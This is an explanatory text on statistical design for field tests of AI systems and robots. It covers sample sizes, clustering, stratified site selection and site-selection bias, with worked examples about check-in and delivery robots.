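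Even a trial with thousands of patients can leave a loose upper limit on the rate of harm. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested advice from the language model GPT-4o in 16 Kenyan clinics. Independent reviewers attributed no serious adverse event to the AI. The main analysis covered 4,693 patients whose clinicians used it, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,600. The team warns that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Staff also phoned patients only 3 and 14 days after the visit, so they would have missed a harm that took a month to appear.

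The limit applies only to the communities in the sample. If the check-in robot handles 10,000 check-ins in one town without a fault, the fault rate in that town is probably below 0.03%. For a claim about communities, however, the town counts as only one independent observation. The exact version of the formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives an upper limit of 95% on the share of communities with the fault, so it could occur in nearly all the others. Testing three communities without finding the fault lowers the limit to 63%, ten to 26% and thirty to just under 10%. These figures hold only if the company picked the communities at random and would certainly have noticed the fault in any of them.

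### The chance of including an affected community

The company can use the same reasoning to decide how many communities to visit. Suppose a behaviour can occur in a share q of the target communities. A randomly chosen community lacks it with probability 1 − q, and k randomly chosen communities all lack it with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. The chance of including at least one affected community is therefore 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

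If a behaviour occurs in 10% of communities, a random sample of three has a 27% chance of including at least one where it occurs. Raising that chance to 95% takes 29 communities. It takes five if the behaviour occurs in half of communities, and 299 if it occurs in 1% of them.

The company doesn't know q when it plans the test. Vets who survey animals for a disease don't know how common it is either, so they choose a "design prevalence", which *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring* defines as a hypothetical level of disease against which they measure a survey's sensitivity. If they choose 10% and find no cases, up to 10% of the population could still have the disease. A robot company can likewise choose the smallest q that it wants the test to detect.

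That choice can change the number of units to test several times over. In *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland*, vets would have to test nine animals from each of 62 herds per zone to detect a virus present in 5% of herds, but only nine herds to detect one present in 30%.

The formula also assumes that there are many more target communities than test sites. Suppose the company has only 20 target communities and two are affected. Choosing 16 at random gives a 97% chance of including at least one affected community. Sixteen is fewer than 29, but it is still most of the places where the company wants to sell the robot.

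### Seeing the behaviour during the test

A test can miss the behaviour even in an affected community if it covers too few interactions. If the behaviour occurs in a share r of interactions there, the chance of seeing it at least once in m interactions is d = 1 − (1 − r)ᵐ. Each site has probability q of being affected, so the chance of seeing the behaviour at a given site is qd, and the chance of seeing it at one or more of k sites is 1 − (1 − qd)ᵏ.

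*Changes in the risk management of Salmonella enterica subspecies diarizonae* describes a survey that Swedish vets planned this way. They wanted 95% confidence of detecting an infection present in 1% of sheep herds, and they expected to identify an infected herd 95% of the time. They calculated that they needed 315 herds, which agrees with the formula, then raised the number to 474 because many farmers might not respond. Anyone who needs the consent of clinics or town councils could do the same.

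Suppose the check-in company can afford 30,000 check-ins, the fault occurs in 10% of communities, and it affects one check-in in 1,000 there.

| Communities | Check-ins in each | Chance of seeing the fault in an affected community | Chance of seeing it at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | Over 99.9% | 10% |
| 3 | 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 27% |
| 10 | 3,000 | 95% | 63% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 63% | 86% |
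| 100 | 300 | 26% | 93% |
| 300 | 100 | 10% | 94% |

If the company tests in one community, it will almost certainly find the fault if it is there, but there is a 90% chance that it isn't. Testing in 300 communities works best. The company would probably miss the fault in any given community, but about 30 of them are affected and it needs to find the fault in only one. Spreading the check-ins across more communities gains almost nothing. Even with one check-in in each of 30,000 communities, the chance of finding the fault would be only 95%.

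The calculation treats check-ins as independent, but for some faults they aren't. For example, if the robot merges records only for people with certain names, ten check-ins by the same patient count as one, so the company should use the number of different patients for m.

### Adding the cost of each site

Setting up 300 clinics costs money, because each needs a contract, staff training and perhaps a translation. If the company has $30,000 and each check-in costs $1 to record, it can work out the best plan for different set-up costs, using the same q and r as before.

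| Set-up cost per site | Best number of sites | Check-ins at each | Chance of seeing the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 300 or more | 100 or fewer | 94–95% |
| $100 | About 55 | About 450 | 87% |
| $500 | 22 | About 860 | 73% |
| $2,000 | 8 | 1,750 | 50% |
| $5,000 | 4 | 2,500 | 32% |

As sites become more expensive, the company should use fewer of them and run more check-ins at each. At $500 per site, spreading the test over 50 sites would leave money for only 100 check-ins at each, and the chance of finding the fault would fall from 73% to 38%. Even so, every plan in the table uses fewer than 3,000 check-ins per site, the number at which the chance of seeing the fault in an affected community reaches 95%. A company that already has 10,000 clean check-ins from one clinic should nearly always spend its next dollar at another site.

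### Estimating an average

Estimating an average requires a different calculation. Check-ins at one clinic share a receptionist, a building and local routines, so their results tend to be alike and each new one adds less information. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how alike they are. *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation* defines it as the variance between groups divided by the sum of the variances between and within groups. ρ would be 0 if all clinics had the same completion rate, and 1 if every patient at a clinic had the same result and only the clinics differed.

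If m check-ins at one clinic are independent and each has a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of m. A correlation of ρ between every two check-ins adds m(m − 1)ρ. The variance of the sum, and therefore of the average, is then larger by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information.

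Suppose ρ is 0.05 and the company records 3,000 check-ins. With 1,000 at each of three sites, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95, so the 3,000 check-ins give about as much information as 59 independent ones. With 100 at each of 30 sites, the design effect is 5.95, and the same total gives about as much information as 504 independent check-ins.

Running the three sites for longer would hardly help. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches but never exceeds k/ρ. Three sites can therefore provide at most 3/0.05 = 60 independent observations, and the first 3,000 check-ins already provide 59. Thirty sites can provide at most 600. The 10,000 check-ins from one town described at the start are equivalent to fewer than 20 independent observations of the average over all communities.

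If patients complete 95% of 3,000 check-ins without help, a calculation that ignores clustering gives a margin of error of 0.8 percentage points. The correct margin is about 2 points if the check-ins come from 30 sites and about 12 if they come from three. The three-site margin is so large partly because three sites are too few to show how much sites vary, and statisticians widen the margin to allow for that. Because 95% plus or minus 12 points runs past 100%, the three-site test shows little about the average except that it is probably high.

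Unequal site sizes lower the ceiling further. The Kenyan clinics contributed between 285 and 1,489 patients each, with a standard deviation of about half the average. Under the usual correction for unequal sizes, that much variation would cut the ceiling for 30 sites from 600 to about 480.

The ceiling can make it impossible to compare two versions of a system. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, telling a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 independent trials of each version, with the conventional 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) gives a quick check that the comparison is possible, which is that this number multiplied by ρ must be smaller than the number of sites for each version. With ρ = 0.05 the product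 is 17.8, so each version needs at least 18 sites, however many trials each site runs.

Eighteen sites per version is a bad choice, though, because each site would have to run about 1,700 trials. With 25 sites per version, 47 trials per site would be enough. Those figures assume that each site tests only one version. If every site tests both, as in a crossover trial, much of the difference between sites cancels out and the company needs fewer sites.

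### How many robots at each site

Two robots of the same model can behave differently. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which trained robots on the pooled experience of a large fleet, cites variations in hardware and calibration as the reason for testing on two robots that had contributed nothing to the training. It ran 60 trials of each task on each robot. The 120 trials per task show how a skill carries over to two new machines, but a sample of two can easily miss a defect that affects only some machines. If 10% of robots have a bad sensor, a sample of two includes at least one of them only 19% of the time. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) ran each task in a single robot cell and acknowledges that it can't measure how results differ between cells.

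Adding robots at the same sites reduces the error from differences between robots, but not the error from differences between sites. Suppose 5% of the variation in results is between sites, 5% is between robots at the same site, and the rest is between individual check-ins. Each of the following plans has 3,000 check-ins.

| Plan | Robots in total | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sites, one robot each | 3 | 30 |
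| 3 sites, ten robots each | 30 | 54 |
| 30 sites, one robot each | 30 | 275 |

The last two plans use the same number of robots, but spreading them out makes the test five times as informative. With only one robot per site, though, the company can't tell whether a bad result comes from the robot or the clinic. Putting a second robot in a few clinics, or swapping robots between clinics halfway through, would help separate the two causes. For a software agent, extra copies at one site add even less information, because they start out identical and differ only in what they have stored since.

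The people who run the test also affect the results. *RoboChallenge* (2025) reports that the measured success rate for the same task, model and props can range from 0% to 100%. Some testers placed objects based on how earlier attempts had gone, which improved later attempts. If one engineer visits all 30 clinics, that engineer's habits will affect every result, and adding more clinics won't remove the error.

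Successive jobs can depend on each other too. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, each job starts from the state the last one left. The paper recommends counting whole runs as the observations or accounting for the dependence between jobs. If a shopkeeping agent stocks its shelves badly on Monday, that will affect its sales on Tuesday, so a week of sales is closer to one observation than to several hundred.

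### Where the inputs come from

The company can estimate ρ from a pilot. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, which took place at an eye clinic in Bangladesh, used the clinic's own pilot data to estimate a ρ of 0.15 between patients seen on the same day. With eight patients a day, the design effect was 2.05, so the planned 924 patients provided about as much information as 450 independent patients. But this ρ describes how days differ within one clinic, and no single-site pilot can measure how much clinics in different communities differ.

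Published trials are another source of values for ρ. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* (Stuart, Becque and colleagues, 2020) calculated ρ for the outcomes of 17 British primary care trials. *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation coefficients in school-based cluster randomised controlled trials* (Parker, Nunns and colleagues, 2025) analysed five school studies. Both the setting and the outcome have to match the company's own test. In the pilot for *Dipsticks and point-of-care Microscopy in Urinary Tract Infections in primary care*, ρ ranged from 0.00 to 0.44 across outcomes and was highest for those related to antibiotic use. A robot's completion rate might vary little between clinics while complaints about it vary a lot, so the company needs a separate ρ for each outcome it cares about.

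With 3,000 check-ins as before, the effective sample size changes greatly over that range.

| ρ | 3 sites of 1,000 | 30 sites of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 273 | 1,508 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 504 |
| 0.15 | 20 | 189 |
| 0.44 | 7 | 67 |

An error in ρ can leave a study unable to reliably detect the effect it was designed to find. Hemming and colleagues describe a planned trial of support workers who would encourage new mothers to breastfeed. The region had 40 teams of midwives, 20 for each group, and similar trials had found values of ρ from 0.005 to 0.07. At the lower value, 22 women per team would be enough to detect a rise from 40% to 50%. At the higher value, no number of women per team would be enough, and the smallest rise the trial could reliably detect was 12 percentage points. Hemming and colleagues strongly advise against choosing a lower ρ just because it makes the plan work.

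Planners of software trials face the same risk. *Enhancing Continuous Medication Safety Through e-Prescription and Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a plan with five groups of medical practices and pharmacies using the software and five without it. It assumes a ρ of 0.05 and cites a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* puts the limit on ρ at 0.079 for five groups on each side and the effect size the trial is designed to detect. If the true value is 0.09, still within the typical range, recruiting more patients can't raise the trial's chance of success to the planned 80%.

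Few AI trials have measured how much an effect varies from site to site. In the Kenyan trial, the odds of treatment failure with the AI were 0.76 times the odds without it, pooled over the 16 clinics. Agweyu and colleagues estimated the standard deviation of this effect between clinics as 0.22 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.67. If 0.22 is right, most clinics would have a true odds ratio between about 0.5 and 1.2. At 0.01, the AI would have nearly the same effect in every clinic, while at 0.67 it could nearly triple the odds of failure in some.

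The trial enrolled 9,691 patients but couldn't distinguish between these possibilities, partly because treatment seldom failed. The main analysis included 196 failures, about 12 per clinic. The clinics also belonged to one private network in and around Nairobi, so the spread across all Kenyan clinics may well be wider. Robot trials have a similar problem. Kim and Jeon estimated that the robot seal Paro's effect on agitation had a variance of 0.018 between trials, but they had only four studies.

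The company can estimate the rate r from logs, a desk test or a count of whatever triggers the fault. If the robot fails for patients with two family names and 2% of a clinic's patients have them, r is at most 2%. The company can estimate q by counting how many target communities have the feature that causes the fault. For *A meta-analysis-guided sampling plan*, Indian vets could take the expected share of infected animals from earlier surveys, but no comparable surveys exist for most faults in robots and agents.

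The company should therefore try a range of values. For the plan with 30 communities and 1,000 check-ins in each, the chance of seeing the fault was 86%. That chance drops to 62% if q is 5% instead of 10%, and rises to 98% if q is 20%. If the fault affects one check-in in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the chance falls to 25%. Spreading the same 30,000 check-ins over 300 communities would raise that only to 26%, because 30,000 check-ins are too few for a fault this rare, however they are distributed.

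### RoboArena: one test at seven universities

Robotics researchers have shown that a test can be spread over several institutions without a large central budget. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared seven policies at seven universities that all had the same model of robot arm. A policy is a program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. An evaluator requested two policies from a central server without being told which they were, arranged some objects, wrote an instruction and ran both policies from the same starting position. The evaluator then scored each policy from 0 to 100 and said which was better.

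The universities made 612 paired comparisons. To check the resulting ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. The ranking from the paired comparisons agreed with this full ranking better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy did. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

The comparison somewhat favours RoboArena, because the full ranking used the same tasks in the same rooms as the paired comparisons, while the conventional test used different ones. Still, it supports the idea that varied conditions can be more useful than careful repetition. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that letting evaluators choose their own tasks makes it hard to change one condition at a time.

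Pairing the policies also reduces the problem of clustering. Bad lighting in one laboratory hurts both policies, so it may have little effect on the choice between them. Pairing doesn't reduce the problem for an average success rate. With ρ = 0.05, 612 attempts divided evenly among seven sites would be equivalent to about 115 independent observations of that rate, and no number of attempts at those sites could provide more than 140.

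Seven universities are also too few to reliably find a behaviour that occurs in 10% of communities. A random sample of seven communities would include an affected one only about 52% of the time, and robotics laboratories are not a random sample. The evaluators were robotics researchers, and the tests did not involve the general public. The arrangement would suit a field test better if the partners were clinics or post offices. Each could run a modest number of trials with its own staff, using shared definitions of success. RoboArena gives evaluators one comparison of their own policy for each comparison they run, and a group of hospitals considering the same robot could arrange a similar exchange.

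### When 29 communities are too many

Most companies can't afford to visit 29 communities, but even a start-up with two robots can find faults by visiting far fewer.

The cheapest way to improve the test is to make the fault more likely to appear at each site. If the company suspects that the robot confuses patients with similar names, it can invite such patients to check in. Suppose this raises r from one in 1,000 to one in ten. Thirty check-ins would then reveal the fault in an affected community 96% of the time. Testing 30 communities with 30 check-ins each would find the fault with 95% probability, compared with 86% for the original plan, and would need 900 check-ins instead of 30,000.

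European plans for detecting chronic wasting disease, a fatal illness of deer, target animals more likely to be infected. One design in *Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids* picks up to 100 areas at random, then takes 30 animals in each from higher-risk groups. In an example in *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)*, one group of animals is five times as likely to be infected as the rest. Taking 80% of samples from that group instead of 10% reduces the number needed for the same chance of detection from 50 to 17.

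Because vets still choose the areas at random, they can estimate how many have the disease. They can't get the usual infection rate directly from the sample, because they examined mainly the animals most at risk. Similarly, the company could estimate what share of communities has the name problem, but not how often ordinary patients would run into it.

If sites are expensive, the company also has to choose the communities deliberately. Suppose it uses its list of local features to pick places where the fault has a 50% chance of occurring instead of 10%. Testing five of these sites with 30 targeted check-ins each would have a 96% chance of finding the fault, compared with 32% for the best untargeted plan for $30,000. The targeted plan would cost $25,150, at $5,000 per site and $1 per check-in.

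This advantage depends on the list being right. If the five communities are no more likely to have the fault than any others, the chance of finding it drops to about 40%. Choosing sites deliberately also prevents the company from estimating how common the fault is. If three of the five sites show the fault, the company can't conclude that 60% of its target communities have it, because it chose sites where the fault was likely. If none of them shows it, the company has learned about that fault in places of that kind, but little about faults it never thought of.

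The company can also save money by visiting communities one at a time and stopping when it sees the fault. It can then repair the robot before visiting the rest. If the fault affects 10% of communities, sites are chosen at random, and the test always reveals the fault where it exists, a plan for up to 29 sites will end after nine or ten on average. The company will visit all 29 only if the fault is absent or the first 28 communities happen to be unaffected.

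These savings don't apply to averages. A company that wants the completion rate over all its target communities needs to choose sites without regard to the expected result, and test enough of them to raise the ceiling k/ρ. If it can test only five, it should publish the five rates separately, without an overall average.

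## Choosing the communities and getting access to them

Suppose the company with the pavement delivery robot hopes to sell it in 400 towns and can afford to test it in 12. What it can conclude about the other 388 depends on how it picks the 12. It would be easiest to take whichever towns reply to its emails, but there is good evidence that willing sites can give better results than the others would.

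### Drawing 12 towns from 400

The company first has to decide which communities it wants to learn about. ACAPS's *Purposive Sampling and Site Selection*, a guide for humanitarian assessments, puts the choice of groups and sites after the team has decided what it needs to know and before it designs forms or plans transport. A company that plans transport first tends to test in places that are easy to reach.

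The next step is to build what statisticians call a sampling frame, a list of all the target communities. *Sample Design* (Hubbard, Lin and colleagues, 2016) defines a probability sample as one in which every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. A town missing from the list has no chance of selection, so the sample can't represent it. If the company builds its list from past customers' addresses, it will leave out towns where nobody has ordered from it, and those may be the towns where residents find the robot strangest.

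For every town on the list, the company then records the few features it expects to matter. Its interviews suggested three: many children walk home alone, most pavements are narrow, and people give directions by landmarks instead of house numbers. A rough yes or no is enough for each, and school travel surveys, street maps and a phone call can supply it. Three yes-or-no features give eight combinations. Each combination is a stratum, meaning a group of communities that are alike in the features that should affect the result. (The numbers below are invented.)

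| Difficult features in the town | Towns on the list | Towns drawn | Towns each one stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 2 | 60 |
| Children | 80 | 2 | 40 |
| Narrow pavements | 60 | 2 | 30 |
| Landmarks | 40 | 2 | 20 |
| Children and narrow pavements | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Children and landmarks | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Narrow pavements and landmarks | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| All three | 20 | 1 | 20 |

The company draws towns at random within each stratum. If it ignored the strata and drew 12 towns from the whole list, it would have a 54% chance of missing all 20 towns that have all three features.

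Suppose the robot needs human help with 2% of deliveries in towns with no difficult feature, 4% in towns with one, 10% in towns with two and 24% in towns with all three. The plain average of the 12 towns is 6.8%, which is too high because towns with two or three difficult features make up a third of the sample but only a quarter of the list. Weighting each town by the number of towns it represents gives 5.6%, the correct figure for all 400.

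Four of the strata have only one town in the sample, so the company can't tell how much the towns within each of them differ. To avoid this, it could merge similar strata before drawing the sample, or use fewer features to define them. Adding a fourth yes-or-no feature would create 16 strata, more than the 12 towns the company can afford.

Sometimes one authority controls access to several sites. If a county council can grant permission for all its towns, it may take less work to draw counties first and then towns within them. *sitepickR* (Badillo-Goicoechea, Olsen and Stuart, 2022) provides software for this kind of two-stage draw. It was designed for school districts and schools, but it also works for sites such as counties and health clinics.

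### Matching the selection to the claim

A random draw is not always the best choice, because the right method depends on what the company wants to claim.

| Method | How the company would pick towns | What it can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 12 names from the whole list | An average over all 400 towns | Anything about rare kinds of town that the draw missed |
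| Stratified random | Random names within each stratum | An average, with every stratum included | A precise figure for one small stratum |
| Deliberately varied | Towns as different from each other as possible | That a result holds in quite different conditions | How common a problem is |
| Extreme cases | The towns where the robot should do worst | That a fault is possible | How the robot does on average |

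People often call any of these samples representative, a term that *spsurvey*, a guide to software for sampling places, calls vague. The guide's minimum condition is that a random mechanism must select the sites, because its estimates rest on known chances of selection. Choosing "typical" towns doesn't meet this condition, and Laerd Dissertation's *Purposive sampling* warns students that a typical case is not necessarily representative.

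Extreme cases are useful for finding faults, but a quiet town can have its own hazards. For example, a driver who rarely meets anyone on the pavement may reverse out of a drive without looking.

### Choosing towns that can stand in for the rest

A company may also want to predict the result in each town it leaves out. Egami and Lee proposed a method for this in 2024 called synthetic purposive sampling, which *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) summarises. It picks a fixed number of sites, together with weights, so that a weighted average of the chosen sites resembles each site left out.

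Suppose 20% of children in town A walk home alone and the typical pavement is 1.4 metres wide. In town B the figures are 40% and 1.8 metres, and in town C they are 30% and 1.6 metres. An equal mixture of A and B matches C exactly on both features. If the robot needs help with 8% of deliveries in A and 4% in B, the company can predict a rate of 6% for C without testing there.

There are about 3 × 10²² ways to choose 12 towns from 400, so a computer has to search for a set whose mixtures come close to as many of the other towns as possible.

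Egami and Lee's guarantee puts an upper limit on the average squared error of the predictions, but it requires smoothness, meaning that towns with similar features have similar results, with no sudden jumps. Kerbs could easily break this condition. If the robot can climb 11 centimetres, it will manage in a town with 6-centimetre kerbs and get stuck in one with 14-centimetre kerbs. A half-and-half mixture of these two towns predicts that the robot will get stuck half the time in a town with 10-centimetre kerbs, where it would have no trouble. A by-law that bans robots above a certain weight would produce a similar jump. The prediction can also fail if the towns differ in something that nobody recorded.

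The method also penalises outlying sites. This makes sense for predicting results in ordinary towns, because one unusual town could distort many predictions. But it may lead a company to avoid the places where a fault is most likely to appear, so the company should add one or two extreme towns and report their results separately.

Choosing sites carefully doesn't always work better than choosing them at random. *AExGym* (2024), a set of test problems for experimental methods, includes a task in which a program picks a few sites and then predicts whether the average effect at each remaining site is positive or negative. Picking sites at random led to better predictions than using a standard optimal-design method. This result comes from one dataset and a different method from Egami and Lee's, but it is a reason to compare any elaborate procedure with random selection before relying on it.

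### When the four hardest towns refuse

The stratified draw gave the company 12 towns. Suppose the four towns with two or three difficult features all refuse, perhaps because their councils expect the same trouble the company does.

If the company tests only in the remaining eight towns, its weighted average falls from 5.6% to 3.2%. That figure is correct for the 300 towns with at most one difficult feature, but the company has learned nothing about the other 100. If it replaces the other four with easy towns, the average will still be about 3%, and because the total is back to 12, a reader may never notice that the more difficult towns are missing.

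A better rule is to put the towns in each stratum in random order before contacting anyone. When a town refuses, the company approaches the next one in the same stratum. R-universe's *sitepickR* describes a program that also allows for refusals and chooses replacements in a way meant to limit the bias. A project at the US Institute of Education Sciences compared several methods of selecting schools and replacing those that refuse, so a company doesn't have to invent its own.

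Replacement within a stratum works fully only if the towns that agree resemble the ones that refuse, and they may not. Suppose half the towns with two difficult features would agree, and the robot needs help with 7% of deliveries in those towns and 13% in the towns that would refuse. Suppose half the towns with all three features would also agree, and the figures are 16% and 32%. The company's estimate will then be 4.6%, which is a large improvement on 3.2% but still a full percentage point too low.

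If every town in the four hard strata refuses, the company should limit its claim to the 300 towns it could sample. It can still work out the range of possible averages for all 400. If the robot never needed help in the missing 100 towns, the overall rate would be 2.4%, and if it always needed help, the rate would be 27.4%. That range is too wide to be of much use, but it shows how much the towns that refused could change the average.

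The company should publish how many towns it approached in each stratum and how many refused. It can also ask the towns that refused for something smaller, such as permission to measure pavements and count schoolchildren for an afternoon.

Olsen, Orr and colleagues (2013), in *External Validity in Policy Evaluations that Choose Sites Purposively*, treat deliberate site selection as if each site had some unknown chance of entering the sample. If that chance is related to the result, the average is biased, and the expected error is the covariance between the two divided by the average chance. Suppose half of all towns are easy, with 2% of deliveries needing help, and half are hard, with 10%, so the true average is 6%. If 60% of easy towns agree to take part but only 20% of hard ones do, three-quarters of the sample will be easy towns and the average will be 4%. The formula gives the same error,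 since a covariance of −0.8 divided by an average chance of 0.4 is −2 points. Recruiting more towns in the same way would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be 2 points too low.

### What Opower's first sites got wrong

This error is called site-selection bias, and researchers can rarely measure it because few programmes have enough trials. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) examines an exception, Opower, an American company that sent households letters with energy-saving tips and a comparison of their electricity use with their neighbours'. By February 2013, Opower had run 111 randomised trials with 58 electricity companies, covering 8.6 million households.

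In the first ten trials, the letters reduced electricity use by about 1.7%. Allcott used detailed data on the 508,000 households in those trials to predict the average reduction in the next 101 trials. He adjusted for differences between the households, such as house size and electric heating, in two ways, which gave predictions of about 1.7% and 1.9%. The average reduction in the later trials was 1.26%, so the predictions were too high by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points, or roughly one-third and one-half of the actual reduction. Errors of that size would have overstated the first year's savings from a national programme by $560 million to $920 million.

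One of the adjustments made the prediction worse. The letters worked better in homes with electric heating, and more of the later households had it (36%, against 12% in the first ten trials), so adjusting for it raised the predicted effect, but the real effect went down. Allcott also found no correlation between the predicted and actual results of individual sites. A World Bank blog post on an earlier version of the study points out that it is very hard to measure every characteristic that might matter.

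Allcott traces the early success to several causes. Electricity companies in places with many environmentalists were keener to join, and their customers responded more to the letters. Many companies began with households that used a lot of electricity and had more to save, then extended the scheme to others. Investor-owned companies tended to join later, and the letters had less effect on their customers.

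Opower's founders started with people they knew, made cold calls, and approached 50 to 100 electricity companies to get their first ten. An earlier experiment, with notices hung on about 300 doors in a wealthy Californian suburb, had found effects three to six times larger than those in the first ten trials.

Similar selection occurs in other fields, although its effect on results is harder to establish. Allcott describes an evaluation of American job training in which 16 of the 200 invited centres agreed to take part. He also cites two trials of an operation on the neck artery that admitted only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. After the trials found that the operation worked, its use nearly doubled, but death rates were higher at hospitals outside the trials. In education, *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022) cites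 research showing that trials tend to include larger, more urban and more disadvantaged school districts.

The bias can also run the other way, because an organisation that likes trying new things may already have several good programmes, leaving little for another to improve. Allcott's figures come from one kind of letter in one country, so a robot company can't use them to estimate the size of its error. But they show that ten well-run trials spread around a country can share the same bias.

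Uncontrolled observation is still not a better choice. In Allcott's data, randomised trials at other sites predicted a site's result better than non-experimental comparisons at the site itself did.

### Willing partners in AI trials

AI trials are open to the same bias because the things that make a site a good partner often make the system work better. A clinic that volunteers for the check-in robot probably has reliable Wi-Fi, a technician and a manager who wants the trial to succeed. When the robot freezes, someone restarts it within a minute, whereas at a clinic without a technician it might stay frozen for days.

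Checking sites before a trial can make a robot's success rate misleadingly high. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel and colleagues, 2026) recommends visiting a site beforehand to see whether the robot can reasonably do its task there. Researchers should test the Wi-Fi in several places and look for gutters, staircases and poor lighting. These visits save time that would be wasted at unsuitable sites. But if a company rejects every site that fails the visit and reports a success rate only for the rest, it leaves out many of the failures. It should also report how many sites it rejected and why, since some of its customers will have sites with the same obstacles.

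The company can help poorer sites take part by bringing its own internet router and lending a technician. But the trial then shows how the robot performs with this support, which is useful only if customers will get it too. As a compromise, the company can provide both for the first month, then withdraw them and keep recording.

A robot trial can also understate the benefit. A hospital eager to try a check-in robot may already have a good check-in app, so the robot saves its patients little time. A hospital with paper forms and a long queue might gain much more but be too busy to join. The company can look for either pattern by comparing the recorded features of willing sites with those of the full list, and by checking whether sites that joined late did better or worse than those that joined early.

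### Recruiting people within a site

Even a perfect sample of towns can give misleading results if only enthusiasts take part in each one. Suppose 20% of a town's residents volunteer to order food by robot, and 90% of them manage it without help. If only 60% of the other residents could, the rate for the whole town is 66%. To estimate that rate, the company can draw home addresses at random, visit at different times of day, and offer to pay people for their time. It should count those who decline and ask them one or two short questions, such as whether they own a smartphone.

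A delivery robot affects many people who never order anything, including pedestrians who step around it or trip over it. Asking each of them for consent in advance is impractical, and stopping them to ask would change how they behave. Liang and colleagues recommend telling the public about the trial, putting up notices, and moving any that are hard to see. Researchers should also give people a way to contact them, for example to have their data removed, and may need to blur faces in the videos. The robot company would therefore need to put a phone number on the robot, large enough to read as it passes, and have someone answer calls in the local language.

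A polite interpreter might soften a resident's complaint, turning "That thing nearly had my mother over" into "She has some concerns about safety." The company should record the original words where it has permission, and have a second person translate a sample. Ideally, the interpreter shouldn't work for the company or the town council, because residents may be reluctant to criticise either one through its own employee.

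Each site also needs local observers. The school bus cameras in Austin showed how important it is for somebody local to keep records. Liang and colleagues suggest staying in close contact with people such as caretakers and security guards, who often see what the researchers miss. The company could pay a few of them to fill in a short record form, and give them a number to call and the authority to stop the robot. They should report to someone who is outside the team and whose bonus doesn't depend on the trial.

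Observers also need to know what an ordinary day looks like. One member of Liang's team ran a robot in a university rotunda and had trained the handlers to write down anything unusual. On a rainy day, the handlers noted that more people than usual were inside and were lingering instead of walking through. Without that note, someone analysing the data later might have thought the robot had become more interesting.

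### Practical access to public places

Liang and colleagues' checklist has 48 topics, arranged by stage (before, during and after the trial) and by whether they concern the robot, the people involved or the public place. The five researchers based it on their own trials in North America and Europe and on interviews with six other researchers.

Researchers need approval from whoever runs the site, as well as power and internet access, and they have to keep emergency exits clear. They should visit at the time of day when the trial will take place, because conditions at a station, for example, can be very different at night and at noon. Afterwards they should clean up, thank the people who helped and send the results to those who want them.

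In the rotunda trial, the event coordinators asked for far more detail than the researcher had needed to give at earlier sites, and the checklist helped the researcher prepare answers. It didn't prevent one of the robot's motors from overheating, which happened because the rotunda was busier than expected and the robot moved more than usual.

The interviews behind the checklist included perspectives from Asia and Australia, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet consulted an expert with a perspective from the global south. That gap matters for a trial across many communities. They also observe that behaviour considered appropriate in one place can seem rude in another. A notice on a pole may be adequate in a Swedish square but useless in a market where many people don't read the official language, or where everyone expects a stranger to greet the market's elders before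 unloading anything. A team going somewhere new should have local people revise the checklist before asking for permission.

### Tests that sites opt into

*Field Testing of Law Enforcement AI Tools* (2024), from the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advised the American government, contains a field-test checklist for police departments. Using the checklist, a department describes the tool and the limits on its use, then states what officers would do without it. It picks the most rigorous method it can manage, from a blind randomised trial down to a comparison with a similar past case.

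The department also chooses measures that it can record both with and without the tool, and checks whether errors affect some groups more than others. If a tool selects cars for inspection, for example, the department must decide whether to record the race of the driver, the owner or everyone in the car.

The committee recommended that federal agencies publish their test plans and results even if they decide against the tool. Publishing them would also help with site selection, because the record would include departments where a tool failed.

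The committee also proposed that AI companies suggest tests across several sites and that police departments opt in. This could bring the bias back, because departments with good records and spare staff would probably apply first, much like Opower's early partners. The committee's proposed government funding for equipment and research staff would help poorer departments join. The organisers could go further by drawing departments at random within strata and inviting those first.

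The committee would also let a federal agency skip its own test if another agency had already tested the tool under the same use policy and in "substantially similar conditions". This would save money, but how well it works depends on who judges the similarity. An agency that wants to use the exemption should list the features that matter, such as the languages people speak and the quality of the cameras, and compare the two places on each.

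*Real-World AI Evaluation* describes a remote testing sandbox proposed by the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. The sandbox is part of FRAME's plan to make it easier to test AI in many settings by sharing the cost of recruiting people. Thousands of participants would report what they did with a system, including when they gave up, and scripted chatbot sessions would run the same tasks for comparison. A sponsor could pay for a special panel, such as qualified nurses.

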